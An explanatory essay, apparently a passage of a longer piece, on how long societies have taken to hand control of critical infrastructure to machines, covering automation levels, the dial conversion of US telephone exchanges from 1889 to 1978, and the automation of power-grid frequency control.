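# How long societies take to hand critical infrastructure to automated control

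## What counts as handing over control, and how to date it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly endangers life or halts the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications. People once made each control decision in these systems. An operator connected each telephone call, for example, and an attendant opened and closed the valves of a waterworks. Since the late nineteenth century, machines have taken over much of that work, at very uneven speeds. A handover is the transfer of a control decision from a person to a machine that carries it out without waiting for approval. The faster handovers happen, the less time regulators, courts and operating companies have to learn from early failures before the machines are in use everywhere. The pace of past handovers is also evidence in a dispute about whether societies will give AI control of the same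 systems faster.

### One reservoir, run several ways

A town might get its water from a covered reservoir on a hill above it. Pumps fill the reservoir from a treatment works, the town draws it down through the day, and the water has to stay near a chosen depth, say four metres. If the level drops too far, the highest houses lose pressure, and if it rises too far, treated water is lost through the overflow.

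Under hand control, an attendant reads a gauge board, thinks about the hour and the weather, and opens or throttles the inlet valve.

An advisory system recommends an action that a person must still carry out. For example, a computer reads the level, forecasts the evening's demand and recommends starting a second pump at five o'clock, but the pump stays off until somebody starts it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, a survey of how people keep authority over automated systems, say that in this arrangement the machine generates suggestions and people retain the final say. They also note a concern about over-reliance once the machine is more accurate than experienced people. An attendant who has accepted nine hundred recommendations in a row may be contributing little judgment, but this is not a handover because the attendant still formally makes the decision.

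Closed-loop control removes the wait. A machine measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts on the difference by itself. The float valve in a toilet cistern is the household version: as the water falls the float drops, and its arm opens the inlet. At the reservoir, an electronic sensor and controller might set the inflow by a rule like this:

$$q_{in} = q_0 + K(h^* - h)$$

Here $h$ is the measured depth, $h^*$ is the target, $q_0$ is the inflow that matches the town's usual demand, and $K$ is the strength of the response to each metre of error. Suppose $K$ is 100 litres a second per metre and demand rises 20 litres a second above the usual. The level sinks until the error reaches 0.2 metres, at which point the extra inflow equals the extra demand and the sinking stops. The reservoir now sits slightly under its target, and nobody has touched a valve. (Engineers get rid of the leftover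 error with a second term, which keeps growing for as long as the error lasts.)

Automatic protection can use much the same hardware for a different job. A float switch near the roof cuts power to the pumps if the water comes close to the overflow. It only stops a dangerous state, as a relay does when it opens an overloaded circuit, and doesn't regulate the water level from day to day. Installing it still counts as a handover because nobody approves the shutdown, but it hands over only one rare decision. A reservoir could have such a switch for decades while an attendant still worked the valve by hand, so the switch's installation date can't be used to date automatic control of the water level.

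Under supervisory control, machines run the process while people set targets, watch and intervene. For example, one operator in a control room sets target depths for forty reservoirs, monitors them, and steps in when a main bursts. The idea came from planning for remote work on the moon, where radio delay made it impractical to steer a mechanical arm from Earth, so a local computer had to supply the quick reactions. By the early 1980s it described many jobs on Earth. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), from an advisory body to the US government, observed that automation was creating posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In the reservoir example, the machine controls the valve's position but the operator still chooses the target depth, so whether control has been handed over depends on which decision one means.

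Operators in a control room usually monitor and command distant equipment through computer systems called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). *Effectiveness of SCADA System Security Used Within Critical Infrastructure* (Taylor, 2020) describes the typical layout, in which an operator works at a master terminal unit that exchanges data with remote terminal units at the sites, traditionally by modem over a landline. SCADA appealed to companies mainly because it saved them the cost of repeatedly sending people to scattered sites that needed frequent attention. It need not involve a handover of control, since an operator who opens a valve remotely makes the same decision as an attendant who opens it by hand. A decision passes to a machine only when somebody adds a controller or a program that acts on the readings.

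The remaining element is the fallback, meaning the people, skills and equipment that can take over when the automatic system fails. At the reservoir, that is a handwheel, a gauge board, and someone on the rota who knows how far to turn the wheel. An attack on Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015 shows why a fallback matters. According to Taylor, the attackers used stolen passwords to enter the SCADA workstations and take control of circuit breakers, then wiped the infected computers so that nobody could restore the substations remotely. The attack affected more than fifty substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The companies could still operate without remote control, so technicians drove out to the substations and ran the system by hand. The outage lasted almost six hours.

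### Levels and functions

Engineers use a standard scale to describe the steps between manual control and full automation. It derives from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) gives a ten-level version, which the table below paraphrases and applies to the reservoir's second pump.

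| Level | What the computer does | The second pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The attendant decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen lists every combination of pumps |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three that would hold the level |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends pump two at 17:00 |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Pump two starts after a click |
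| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pump two starts in ten minutes unless someone cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pump two starts and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Pump two starts, and the operator can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The program reports the start only if it rates it important |
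| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Pump two starts, with no message and no override |

A handover happens between level 5, where the pump stays off if the operator is distracted, and level 6, where it starts anyway. The value of the veto at level 6 depends on how long the operator has to use it. Ten minutes is enough to telephone someone, but two seconds on a busy screen is almost the same as level 7. From level 7 upward, the machine's authority over the action hardly changes, but the operator knows less about what it has done and is therefore less able to supervise it.

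The scale ranks machines by how much they do without human involvement, not by how sophisticated they are. A cistern's float valve belongs at level 10 because it works without anyone approving or monitoring its actions, whereas a forecasting program with a year of weather data behind it may never rise above level 4. The National Research Council called the levels qualitative and relative, so a move from 3 to 6 is not "three units" of automation. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, report that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people and automation will perform together. That is a serious objection to using the scale as a design tool, but it matters less for history, where the task is to establish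 whether a machine needed human permission to act on a given date.

A single number also blurs different kinds of work. The National Research Council concluded in 1998 that automation varies along three dimensions: acquiring and integrating information, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Two years later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used four functions, which separate the gathering of information from its analysis:

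- gathering information, as when a sensor reads the depth;
- analysing it, as when a program works out that the reservoir will be empty in seven hours;
- choosing an action, as when somebody or something settles on starting pump two;
- carrying it out, as when a motor turns the valve.

A system can be highly automated in one function and manual in another. In a reservoir on SCADA with no automatic controller, readings arrive from every site around the clock and a motor turns the valve, but a person still chooses the action, as when an attendant lived next door. A float valve, by contrast, senses one quantity and analyses nothing, but selects and carries out the action without human help. The National Research Council describes a subtler case in air traffic control. A controller who accepts a computer's suggested instruction to a pilot can speak it over the radio or send it by data link with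 a single keystroke. The controller makes the choice either way, and the data link automates only the carrying out.

A handover requires the machine to both choose the action and carry it out, and dating it by another function can give the wrong date. New sensors, screens and forecasts make a control room look more automatic, and a company may announce them as automation. The National Research Council's definition would include them, because it covers any device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do. But adding these tools is not enough to count as a handover.

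The National Research Council proposed that a task's uncertainty and risk should limit how far up the scale it goes. The consequences are easy to predict when a computer passes responsibility for an aircraft from one controller to the next. They are less certain when it sends an instruction to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, so the council would keep tasks of this kind at the lower levels. Liu and Xu propose a similar scale for AI, graded by risk, with full autonomy for routine work and a purely supporting role in areas such as surgical robots and weapons.

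Automatic protection is hard to fit under any rule based on the stakes alone. A relay that disconnects a failing generator is among the most important devices in a power station, yet it acts without human approval. Engineers accept this because they can decide the right response in advance, and because a person would often be too slow. The argument for keeping a person in the decision is much stronger when high stakes are combined with high uncertainty.

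### Five dates

Once the decision is clear, five dates describe the course of its handover.

- Invention is the first patent on, or working demonstration of, a device that could make the decision, whichever came earlier.
- First regular service is the point at which a machine begins to make the decision routinely for real users. Trials do not count.
- Half converted is the point at which machines make the decision in half of the system.
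- Completion is the point at which the last place where people still made the decision goes over.
- Removal of the fallback is the point at which the operating company gives up the people, skills or equipment that could take the decision back.

The time a handover takes depends on which two events mark its start and end. Suppose an inventor patents a level controller in year 0. A waterworks relies on one from year 12, half of the country's reservoirs have one by year 30, and the last attendant leaves in year 55. A historian interested in how quickly a proven machine spreads counts from first regular service to half converted and gets 18 years. Economists call this spread, from first use to most of the places where a technology could be used, diffusion. Another historian counts from invention to completion and gets 55 years. A third wants to know when the country could no longer go back to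 manual control, and finds that this has not happened, because the companies still keep handwheels and trained crews. All three are right, but a comparison with another industry is useful only if it uses the same pair of events.

The halfway date also depends on what is counted. If a tenth of the reservoirs hold half of the water and the companies convert those first, machines control half of the water long before they control half of the sites. Counting telephones can likewise give a different date from counting exchanges, as can counting railway lines rather than passenger journeys. The completion date has the same problem, because a mandate (a law or rule that obliges operators to install an automatic system by a date) may cover only part of a network. Operators can then meet the deadline in full while people still make the decision in the rest of the network.

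Some dates are missing because the record is vague. Taylor finds no definitive start for SCADA, only a literature that points to the 1960s. Removal of the fallback is especially hard to date because it may consist of a few retirements and a lapsed training course, and skills can be lost well before anyone removes the equipment. Other dates are missing because the event never happened. A system that was automatic from the start has no halfway point of conversion because it had no human decisions to convert. A project that its owners abandon after a trial may have only an invention date. If people later take a decision back from machines, that withdrawal needs its own date.

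If a machine entered regular service forty years ago and in most places people still make the decision it automates, the time from first service to half converted is at least forty years. Statisticians call such an unfinished case censored and keep it in the sample as a minimum. Dropping it would leave only completed handovers, whose average would make societies look quicker to give up control than they have been.

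## Telephone exchanges in the United States, 1889 to 1978

The automation of American telephone exchanges is the best-measured of these handovers. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) reconstructed it from company archives, newspapers and the census in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Their companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), followed the operators who lost their jobs. Both concern AT&T, which dominated American telephony for most of the twentieth century through a group of regional companies called the Bell System.

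Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical switch in March 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and was diverting his calls. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, switched to dial in June 1978.

| Date | Stage | Years since invention |
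|---|---|---|
| March 1889 | Strowger's switch | 0 |
| November 1919 | First AT&T dial service | 30 |
| 1930 | 32% of Bell telephones on dial | 41 |
| 1940 | 60% of Bell telephones on dial | 51 |
| June 1978 | Last manual exchange converted | 89 |

The Bell System had converted half of its telephones to automatic switching by some point in the 1930s, at most 21 years after its automatic exchange in Norfolk opened. Converting the last two-fifths took another 38 years.

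Norfolk was AT&T's first regular automatic service, but a handful of independent telephone companies had been using Strowger's system for years. AT&T engineers saw it working in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two Massachusetts towns in 1904, so regular service in the United States began at least 15 years before Norfolk. The AT&T date matters more for studying how automatic service spread, because the company served nearly 80% of American telephones by 1932.

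### From the cord to the dial

Wires from as many as 10,000 subscribers ran into a switchboard at the local exchange. When somebody wanted to make a call, a lamp lit up in front of an "A" operator, who asked for the number. On some boards she could connect a local call herself by plugging a cord into the right socket. More often she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the circuit. In a large city, a third operator at a "tandem" board might have to link the two exchanges first. The "A" operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. At peak times she might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. Other operators built up long-distance connections, looked up numbers and sorted out calls that had gone wrong.

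With a dial, the caller sends the number directly to the exchange as electrical pulses. In the "step-by-step" type of exchange that grew out of Strowger's design, a call to 2735 goes roughly as follows:

1. The caller dials 2, and two pulses lift the arm of a first switch to its second level. The arm sweeps along that level until it finds a free line to the switches that serve numbers beginning with 2.
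2. The caller dials 7, and a second switch does the same for numbers beginning with 27.
3. The last two digits move a final switch three steps up and five across, to the one pair of contacts that belongs to 2735.
4. If the line is free, the equipment rings it.

The machine selected the path and made the connection without anyone's approval, so it had full control of routing. But customers took over part of the operator's work, since they now had to find the number and enter it correctly. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls.

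Converting an exchange took only a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires out of the manual switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. Each town therefore completed its conversion and lost the old board as a fallback for local calls on practically the same night.

### Why cities strained the switchboard

In a network of $n$ subscribers, each can call $n-1$ others. Counting each pair once gives

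$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible connections. A village exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 of them, and one with 10,000 subscribers has 49,995,000. The second exchange has a hundred times as many customers and about ten thousand times as many pairs. At 45,000 subscribers the count passes one billion.

Most pairs of subscribers never spoke, but operators had to be able to connect any pair on request. This became harder as a city grew, because operators had to reach more positions on the board and learn more exchange names, and a typical call passed through more operators. In its records from the 1910s, AT&T complained of this complexity, a shortage of suitable operators and rising wages. Turnover among operators reached 40% a year. In a 1930 memorandum, the company warned that, at the current rate of growth, the telephone system would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

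Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual service as roughly proportional to the number of pairs of telephones, but it probably rose more slowly than that. In their table of census figures, the number of American telephones rose from 6.1 million in 1907 to 14.3 million in 1922, while the industry's employees per million calls hardly changed, from 12.68 to 12.66. These are national averages over every kind of employee, so they could conceal worsening conditions in the big cities, but they don't suggest that labour per call was rising sharply everywhere.

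### Thirty years before Norfolk

AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902. According to an internal history written in 1937, the early trials brought no significant savings and no better service than manual operation. Manual service was also improving, and by then operators at well-designed boards gave fast and accurate service in exchanges of almost every size. From 1907 the company ran laboratory tests, field studies and cost comparisons almost continuously. In 1917 its engineers advised the regional companies to adopt dial switching in large cities with several exchanges, expecting it to cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80%.

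Ordinary engineering accounted for part of this delay. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that another part arose because AT&T had designed nearly everything in its business besides switching on the assumption that an operator would connect the call.

Before dial service, a caller in a city with several exchanges asked the operator for a name and four digits, such as "Main 2735". A dial with ten holes couldn't transmit a name, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits, and the caller could dial M-A-I and then 2735. Dial service in large cities might not have been possible without this change, which required new telephone numbers and directories as well as new handsets.

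Billing had to change too, because the machine replaced the "A" operator, who wrote the tickets. Exchanges needed other ways to monitor calls, help confused callers and handle emergencies. Some needed new buildings. Dial exchanges also needed hybrid switchboards to pass calls to and from neighbouring exchanges that were still manual. Managers had to recruit maintenance staff and, in the last months before a conversion, fill operating jobs that they knew would soon disappear. The company's costs moved from wages to equipment, and it could change its prices to match only if regulators agreed. Customers had to learn to dial, through newspaper notices, film previews and demonstrations, and some resented it. Preparing a single exchange typically took two to three years.

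The evidence for all this comes mostly from AT&T's own records. They establish that the company made these changes, but they are much weaker evidence of how many years of delay the changes caused. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the records are mostly about improving the switch and cover the accompanying changes only in passing. The two researchers use this to show that AT&T was really trying to change switching, rather than billing or handsets. But it is also consistent with a simpler explanation of the first thirty years, which is that the equipment wasn't good enough.

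### A model of one task that touches the rest

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", one that interacts with all the others, and they give the argument a formal model. A monopolist carries out $n$ activities (billing and directories, say), each of which has a task of its own and also uses the integral task. Any task can be manual or automated. The cost of activity $i$ is

$$g(i) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\gamma_0 + \gamma_i) - \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\gamma_0 = \gamma_i)$$

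where $\gamma_0$ is 1 if the firm has automated the integral task and 0 if it has not, and $\gamma_i$ is the same for the activity's own task. Automating either one saves $\alpha/2$. The term $\beta$ is a bonus for a match, which the firm gets when the two tasks are both manual or both automated. Each automated task requires a fixed investment $\theta$, and the cost of a unit of output is the sum of the $g(i)$ multiplied by $n$, because longer processes are harder to coordinate.

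Suppose there are ten activities, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.15$. The all-manual firm has a unit cost of 85. If it automates only the switch, it saves 0.1 on each activity but loses the matching bonus of 0.15, so its unit cost rises to 90 even if the switch is free. Automating everything lowers the unit cost to 65 but requires eleven investments instead of one. In general, automating the integral task alone can't be profitable whenever $\beta > \alpha/2$, and automating everything is profitable only if the market is large enough or the machines good enough to cover $(1+n)\theta$.

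The model makes the argument precise but does not test it, because nobody has measured $\beta$ for AT&T. It also fits the history only loosely, because a matching task in the model is an automated one, whereas many of AT&T's adjustments were reorganisations in which clerks took over operators' work.

Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of local conversions, added a list from AT&T's archives, and identified 688 cities that had switched to dial by April 1940. They used census data to compare telephone employment before and after conversion, with unconverted cities as the control group. They limited the comparison to cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually converted at once. The number of women working as operators fell by 0.443 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%, though Feigenbaum and Gross put the drop at nearly 50%. The number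 of clerks rose by about 10%, electrical engineers by 14% and managers by 9%, while the number of electricians fell by 10%. The remaining operators were on average a year and a half older, which is consistent with machines having taken over the simplest calls.

Replacing operators did change the jobs around them. Any new machine would require more mechanics, so the extra clerks and managers are better evidence that the work had been reorganised. None of these estimates measures delay, so the claim that interdependence delayed automation at AT&T still rests on archival evidence and the logic of the model.

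### Why the small exchanges came last

By 1919 AT&T had a working switch and the beginnings of a routine for installing it, so the remaining 59 years of the transition need a different explanation. The statistical evidence is much stronger for this period. The cities that converted first were far bigger than those that followed.

| First conversion | Cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
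| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,820 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,870 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,410 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,140 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,060 |

Of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98% were at least partly on dial by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. Population remained the dominant factor when Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for the state and for local employment.

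Their explanation returns to the count of pairs. If manual service costs $c$ per possible connection and the machine lowers this to $c'$, the saving in a market of $Q$ subscribers is about $(c-c')Q^2/2$. Set that against a fixed cost $F$, and the machine pays for itself above a market size of

$$Q^* = \sqrt{\frac{2F}{c-c'}}$$

Suppose a switch breaks even at 10,000 subscribers. For it to break even at 1,000, the ratio of fixed cost to saving has to fall to a hundredth. If switchboard costs grew only in proportion to the number of subscribers, a fall to a tenth would be enough. The faster the cost per subscriber rises with the size of a switchboard, the longer small towns have to wait for the technology, unless they grow in the meantime. There were many small towns. In 1940, 43.5% of Americans lived in rural areas, and Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was automated.

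Market size explains very well the order in which AT&T converted its own exchanges, but the independent companies were an exception. Among them, Strowger's switch caught on especially in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. The switch gave villages night service they otherwise lacked, a benefit that market size doesn't capture.

The city data also stop in 1940, when 40% of Bell telephones were still manual. For later decades, Feigenbaum and Gross extend a pattern they measured in the first twenty years. This extension is reasonable, given where the last manual exchange was.

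### Other explanations

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and regulators limited its return on capital. Although this may have weakened its incentive to cut costs, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that such regulation rewarded spending on equipment, because a company could cite the investment when it asked for higher rates. Newspapers often reported a rate increase alongside the new dials. The monopoly also gave AT&T the scale to spread its fixed costs.

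They acknowledge that the lack of competition is harder to dismiss. They point out that Britain took 64 years to get from its first automatic exchange to the end of manual service (1912 to 1976) and Australia took 79 (1912 to 1991), against 59 for AT&T. This is evidence against explanations specific to American regulation. But state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show what competing companies would have done.

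The diffusion curve shows slowdowns during both the Depression and the Second World War. AT&T planned few conversions in the years after the crash, and wartime restrictions on copper almost stopped installation. Even if the two together delayed the transition by ten years, they would leave nearly fifty years unexplained.

Low wages may also have slowed automation, since a company with plenty of low-paid operators has less reason to replace them. Feigenbaum and Gross had no wage data for individual cities before 1940, so they used the employment rate of young women as a proxy for the tightness of the local labour market. That rate had no detectable relation to whether or when a city converted. The share of young women working as operators did rise before a conversion, by about 0.8 percentage points in the preceding decade, from an average of 3.2%. AT&T's own demand for operators seems to have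 been straining the supply. However, the test depends on how well the employment rate reflects labour-market tightness, and because it compares cities with one another, it can't rule out that low wages slowed conversion across the whole country.

The companion study found that cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940. A past strike had no statistically clear effect. Organised labour, if it mattered, was associated with more conversion, but population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other variable. Company unions had in any case replaced independent operators' unions in the early 1920s.

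Some of the timing depended on the regional companies' managers, who decided when to convert each exchange and didn't always agree. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get it until March 1939.

An advantage of studying AT&T alone is that it had capital, skilled management and full knowledge of the technology, and made its own equipment, so a shortage of any of these can't explain the delay. The case shows that a handover can take most of a century even without such handicaps. It doesn't show how much of the delay came from immature equipment and how much from the need to rearrange the business, because AT&T worked on both at once and no otherwise identical firm faced only one of them. It also doesn't show how common integral tasks are in other industries.

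### The operators

Conversion to dial did not immediately reduce the number of operators nationally, because the network was growing so fast. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when nearly a third of Bell telephones were on dial. By 1940 the number of operators had fallen to about 153,000.

Individual women are hard to trace through the census because most changed their names when they married. For the companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees built online by amateur genealogists to follow some 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 fared worst, and were about 7 percentage points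 less likely to be working at all. Among the women who still had jobs, roughly one in ten had moved to a lower-paid occupation because of the conversion.

Younger women who came after the displaced operators did better. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80% after conversion, but the employment rate of young women held steady as more of them became secretaries or restaurant workers. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear fall in wages, although their data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction. Young women's employment did decline after the switchboards closed in cities that the early Depression had hit hardest.

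## Power grids: frequency, voltage and the control room

A power grid can't wait a few seconds for an operator, as a telephone caller could, because its wires store almost no energy and generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Machines therefore handled the fastest control tasks from the beginning. *The Adaptive Reliability Control System* (Dy Liacco, 1967), a plan for automating the grid around Cleveland, Ohio, listed three kinds of automatic control that had always been part of a power system: governors on turbines, voltage regulation and protective relays. Utilities had since automated regional balancing, the sharing of load among generators and some power plant operations, while people still did everything else.

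Grid operators automated frequency control in stages, and most of the work was automatic by the 1960s. Voltage control developed differently. When mainland Spain lost all power in April 2025, Spanish rules still prevented many power plants from helping to keep the voltage steady.

### Governors, and a clock with two hands

A turbine turns each conventional generator, and all such generators on an alternating-current network rotate in step. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators give up some of their rotational energy and slow slightly, lowering the network's frequency. Iowa State University's lecture notes *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)* explain that frequency therefore indicates an imbalance between supply and demand. A power station can measure it from the speed of its own generator shaft, without outside communication.

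The governor acts on that reading. In the classic design, two weights spin with the shaft. When the shaft slows, they drop inwards and a linkage opens the steam valve. This is closed-loop control, and like the simple reservoir controller it leaves some error. Suppose a 300-megawatt (MW) turbine goes from no load to full load as frequency falls by 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). A fall of 0.02 Hz then adds 2 MW of output. The slowing stops, but the grid runs at 59.98 Hz instead of 60 until somebody raises the governor's setting.

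That was an operator's job, and it required an accurate measure of the error. In IEEE Spectrum, Allison Marsh recounts how Henry Warren, a Boston clockmaker, discovered the problem by accident when a crude motor-driven clock he had connected to the city's supply lost 10 to 15 minutes a day. In 1915 he telephoned the power station to say that its frequency was about half a cycle off. An error of half a cycle in sixty makes a clock lose twelve minutes a day. The staff replied that their instruments were correct, but a research engineer there took Warren seriously and helped him set up a demonstration. His master clock went into service at the L Street station on 23 October 1916.

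The clock had two hands on one face. A pendulum movement drove the black hand, and a motor running on the station's own current drove the gold one. If the gold hand fell behind, the generators were running slow, and the gap widened for as long as they did. An operator watched the gap and adjusted the turbines to close it.

Marsh credits Warren's clocks with regulating over 95% of American electricity lines until the late 1940s, but "regulating" overstates their role. By her description, the clock showed the error and the operator corrected it, so operators gained a better instrument in 1916 but kept control. The clock was important because power stations that hold the same frequency can share electricity. Power companies also had a commercial reason to like it. Warren estimated in 1937 that a company could earn $75,000 if 100,000 customers each ran an electric clock continuously.

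### One frequency, many owners

American utilities began linking their lines at the end of the 1890s, and in 1967 they joined the eastern and western networks. In *Biography of a Technology*, Julie Cohn (2013) describes the result as a single machine with many independent owners, which grew piece by piece without an overall plan. Elsewhere, she notes, a central body usually built the grid.

Once companies had connected their networks, a fall in frequency no longer told any of them who was short of power. Frequency settles at the same value everywhere on a connected network, so a company that reads 59.98 Hz can't tell whether its own customers or somebody else's have increased their demand. The missing information is on the tie lines between companies, because power flows towards the shortage. The Iowa State notes set out the four cases:

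| Frequency | The area's net exports | Where the imbalance arose | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below schedule | In this area | This area raises generation |
| High | Above schedule | In this area | This area lowers generation |
| Low | Above schedule | Elsewhere | The other area raises generation |
| High | Below schedule | Elsewhere | The other area lowers generation |

Automatic controllers for frequency and tie-line flows came into use between the two world wars. Around 1940, utilities were using tie-line control to maintain both the frequency and the agreed exchanges of power, according to Gordon Friedlander's survey in IEEE Spectrum (1965).

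Nathan Cohn was a leading figure in this work, and his daughter, Julie Cohn, used his papers for her history *The grid*. He joined Leeds & Northrup, an instrument maker, on graduating in 1927 and stayed for 48 years, according to Bloor's *Nathan Cohn*, the National Academy of Engineering's memorial tribute. The Iowa State notes mistakenly place him at General Electric.

Engineers combine the two readings in a quantity called area control error, or ACE:

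$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B(F_A - F_S)$$

$NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the area's actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, and $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $B$, the frequency bias, represents how much the area's governors and customers respond when frequency changes. By convention it is a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. The Iowa State version is equivalent but uses a plus sign and a positive bias. Automatic generation control is the closed loop that measures ACE and adjusts the area's generators to bring it back to zero.

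Suppose an area exports 20 MW more than it agreed to, frequency is 0.02 Hz low, and $B$ is −100. Then

$$ACE = 20 - 10(-100)(-0.02) = 20 - 20 = 0$$

The area correctly makes no further change. Its governors and customers have already freed 20 MW in response to the low frequency, and that power is flowing over the tie lines to help a neighbouring area. A controller that responded only to exports would cut generation by 20 MW and worsen the shortage.

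Now suppose that the neighbour, whose bias is −400, has lost a 100 MW generator. Its net exports are 20 MW below schedule, so its own ACE is

$$-20 - 10(-400)(-0.02) = -20 - 80 = -100$$

The controller in the area that lost 100 MW of generation raises output by the same amount. Frequency returns to 60 Hz, and the other area's governors remove the extra generation they had added. This happens without a telephone call between the two companies.

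The arithmetic works this neatly only when each bias matches the area's real response, which utilities had to find by experiment. Friedlander reported American values of 0.5 to 2% of running capacity, so a bias of 100 MW per 0.1 Hz would suit an area with between 5,000 and 20,000 MW running.

ACE uses the total flow over all of an area's tie lines because power doesn't always flow directly from seller to buyer. In one of the Iowa State examples, an area has agreed to send 100 MW to one neighbour and 50 MW to another, but 120 MW flows over the first line and 30 MW over the second, because 20 MW of the second neighbour's power reaches it through the first. Exports still total 150 MW, so the area has nothing to correct.

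Separate companies could now run an interconnected grid without a common control room. Friedlander noted that membership of an American power pool was usually voluntary and that often no central body directed its daily operation. A company needed meters on its own tie lines, an agreed schedule and control of its own generators. It could automate its area even if its neighbours had not. Common ownership did not guarantee a faster handover to automatic control. Britain's state-owned generating board was still testing it on part of its system in 1969.

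### Cheapest power first

ACE measures how many megawatts an area needs to add or remove, but it doesn't determine which generators should change their output. Total cost is lowest when all the generators run at the same incremental cost, meaning the cost of one more unit of output. Suppose an area needs 300 MW from two generators whose incremental costs, in dollars per megawatt-hour, are $2 + 0.01P_1$ and $3 + 0.01P_2$, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are their outputs in megawatts. At 150 MW each, the incremental costs are $3.50 and $4.50, so moving one megawatt from the second generator to the first saves about a dollar an hour. Moving more output keeps saving money until the generators reach 200 MW and 100 MW, where both have an incremental cost of $4.

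In real systems, an expensive generator near a city can be a better choice than a cheap one far away, because long lines waste power. How fast a generator can raise its output also matters. Friedlander described a morning on which load climbs by 10 MW a minute while the cheapest generator can add only 2 MW a minute. Costlier generators have to help, because balancing supply and load takes priority over saving money, and neighbouring systems would otherwise have to cover the gap.

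Around 1940 some utilities were already trying to save fuel by frequently updating their generators' settings. Analog equipment that could divide the load among generators by incremental cost became available about 1950. It represented quantities as continuously varying electrical signals instead of digits. In one common arrangement, an operator set dials for the most economical share of each generator while an analog loop controlled frequency and tie lines. A digital computer could then set the dials instead, often every ten minutes. Detroit Edison began using such a combined system on 21 April 1963. This was a handover because the operator no longer had to approve each new division of the load.

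In other control rooms that Friedlander described, the computer was only an advisory system, which produced reports for the person who did the controlling.

Utilities were slow to give up their analog equipment. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025), which is based partly on interviews with 41 power engineers, traces much of the difficulty to calculating power flows. The equations for a grid form a table with a row and a column for every junction, and an entry is zero unless a line connects the two junctions directly. A model with 25,000 junctions has 625 million entries, of which 99.986% are zero. Early computers lacked the memory and speed to process every entry. In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration in Oregon, published a method that avoids storing and multiplying the zeros. The change to digital equipment sped up in the 1970s and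 was complete by the mid-1980s.

| Date | Step | What corrected the imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| From the early power stations | Governor | The machine, leaving a small error |
| 1916 | Warren's master clock | An operator, guided by the clock |
| About 1940 | Tie-line control in use | An automatic controller for the area |
| About 1950 | Analog loading by incremental cost | Automatic equipment, with operators often setting the economic shares |
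| April 1963 | Detroit Edison's mixed system | A digital computer setting the shares for an analog controller |
| Mid-1980s | End of the change from analog to digital | One machine in place of another |

The digital equipment in the last row often replaced controllers that were already automatic, and those replacements don't count as a second handover. The other dates mark when equipment became available or went into use somewhere. They don't show what share of American generation it controlled, so they can't be used to find a halfway date to compare with the one for telephones.

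### Why relays could not wait for operators

Dy Liacco's engineers in Cleveland wanted to automate much of the work that operators still did. In 1967 operators opened and closed most of the circuit breakers that route power around a grid. They also decided which customers to cut off in an emergency and reconnected the network after a failure. These decisions depended on the condition of the whole grid, and a serious emergency might be unlike any before it. Under-frequency relays helped by automatically disconnecting blocks of customers if frequency fell too far, but they responded to only that one symptom.

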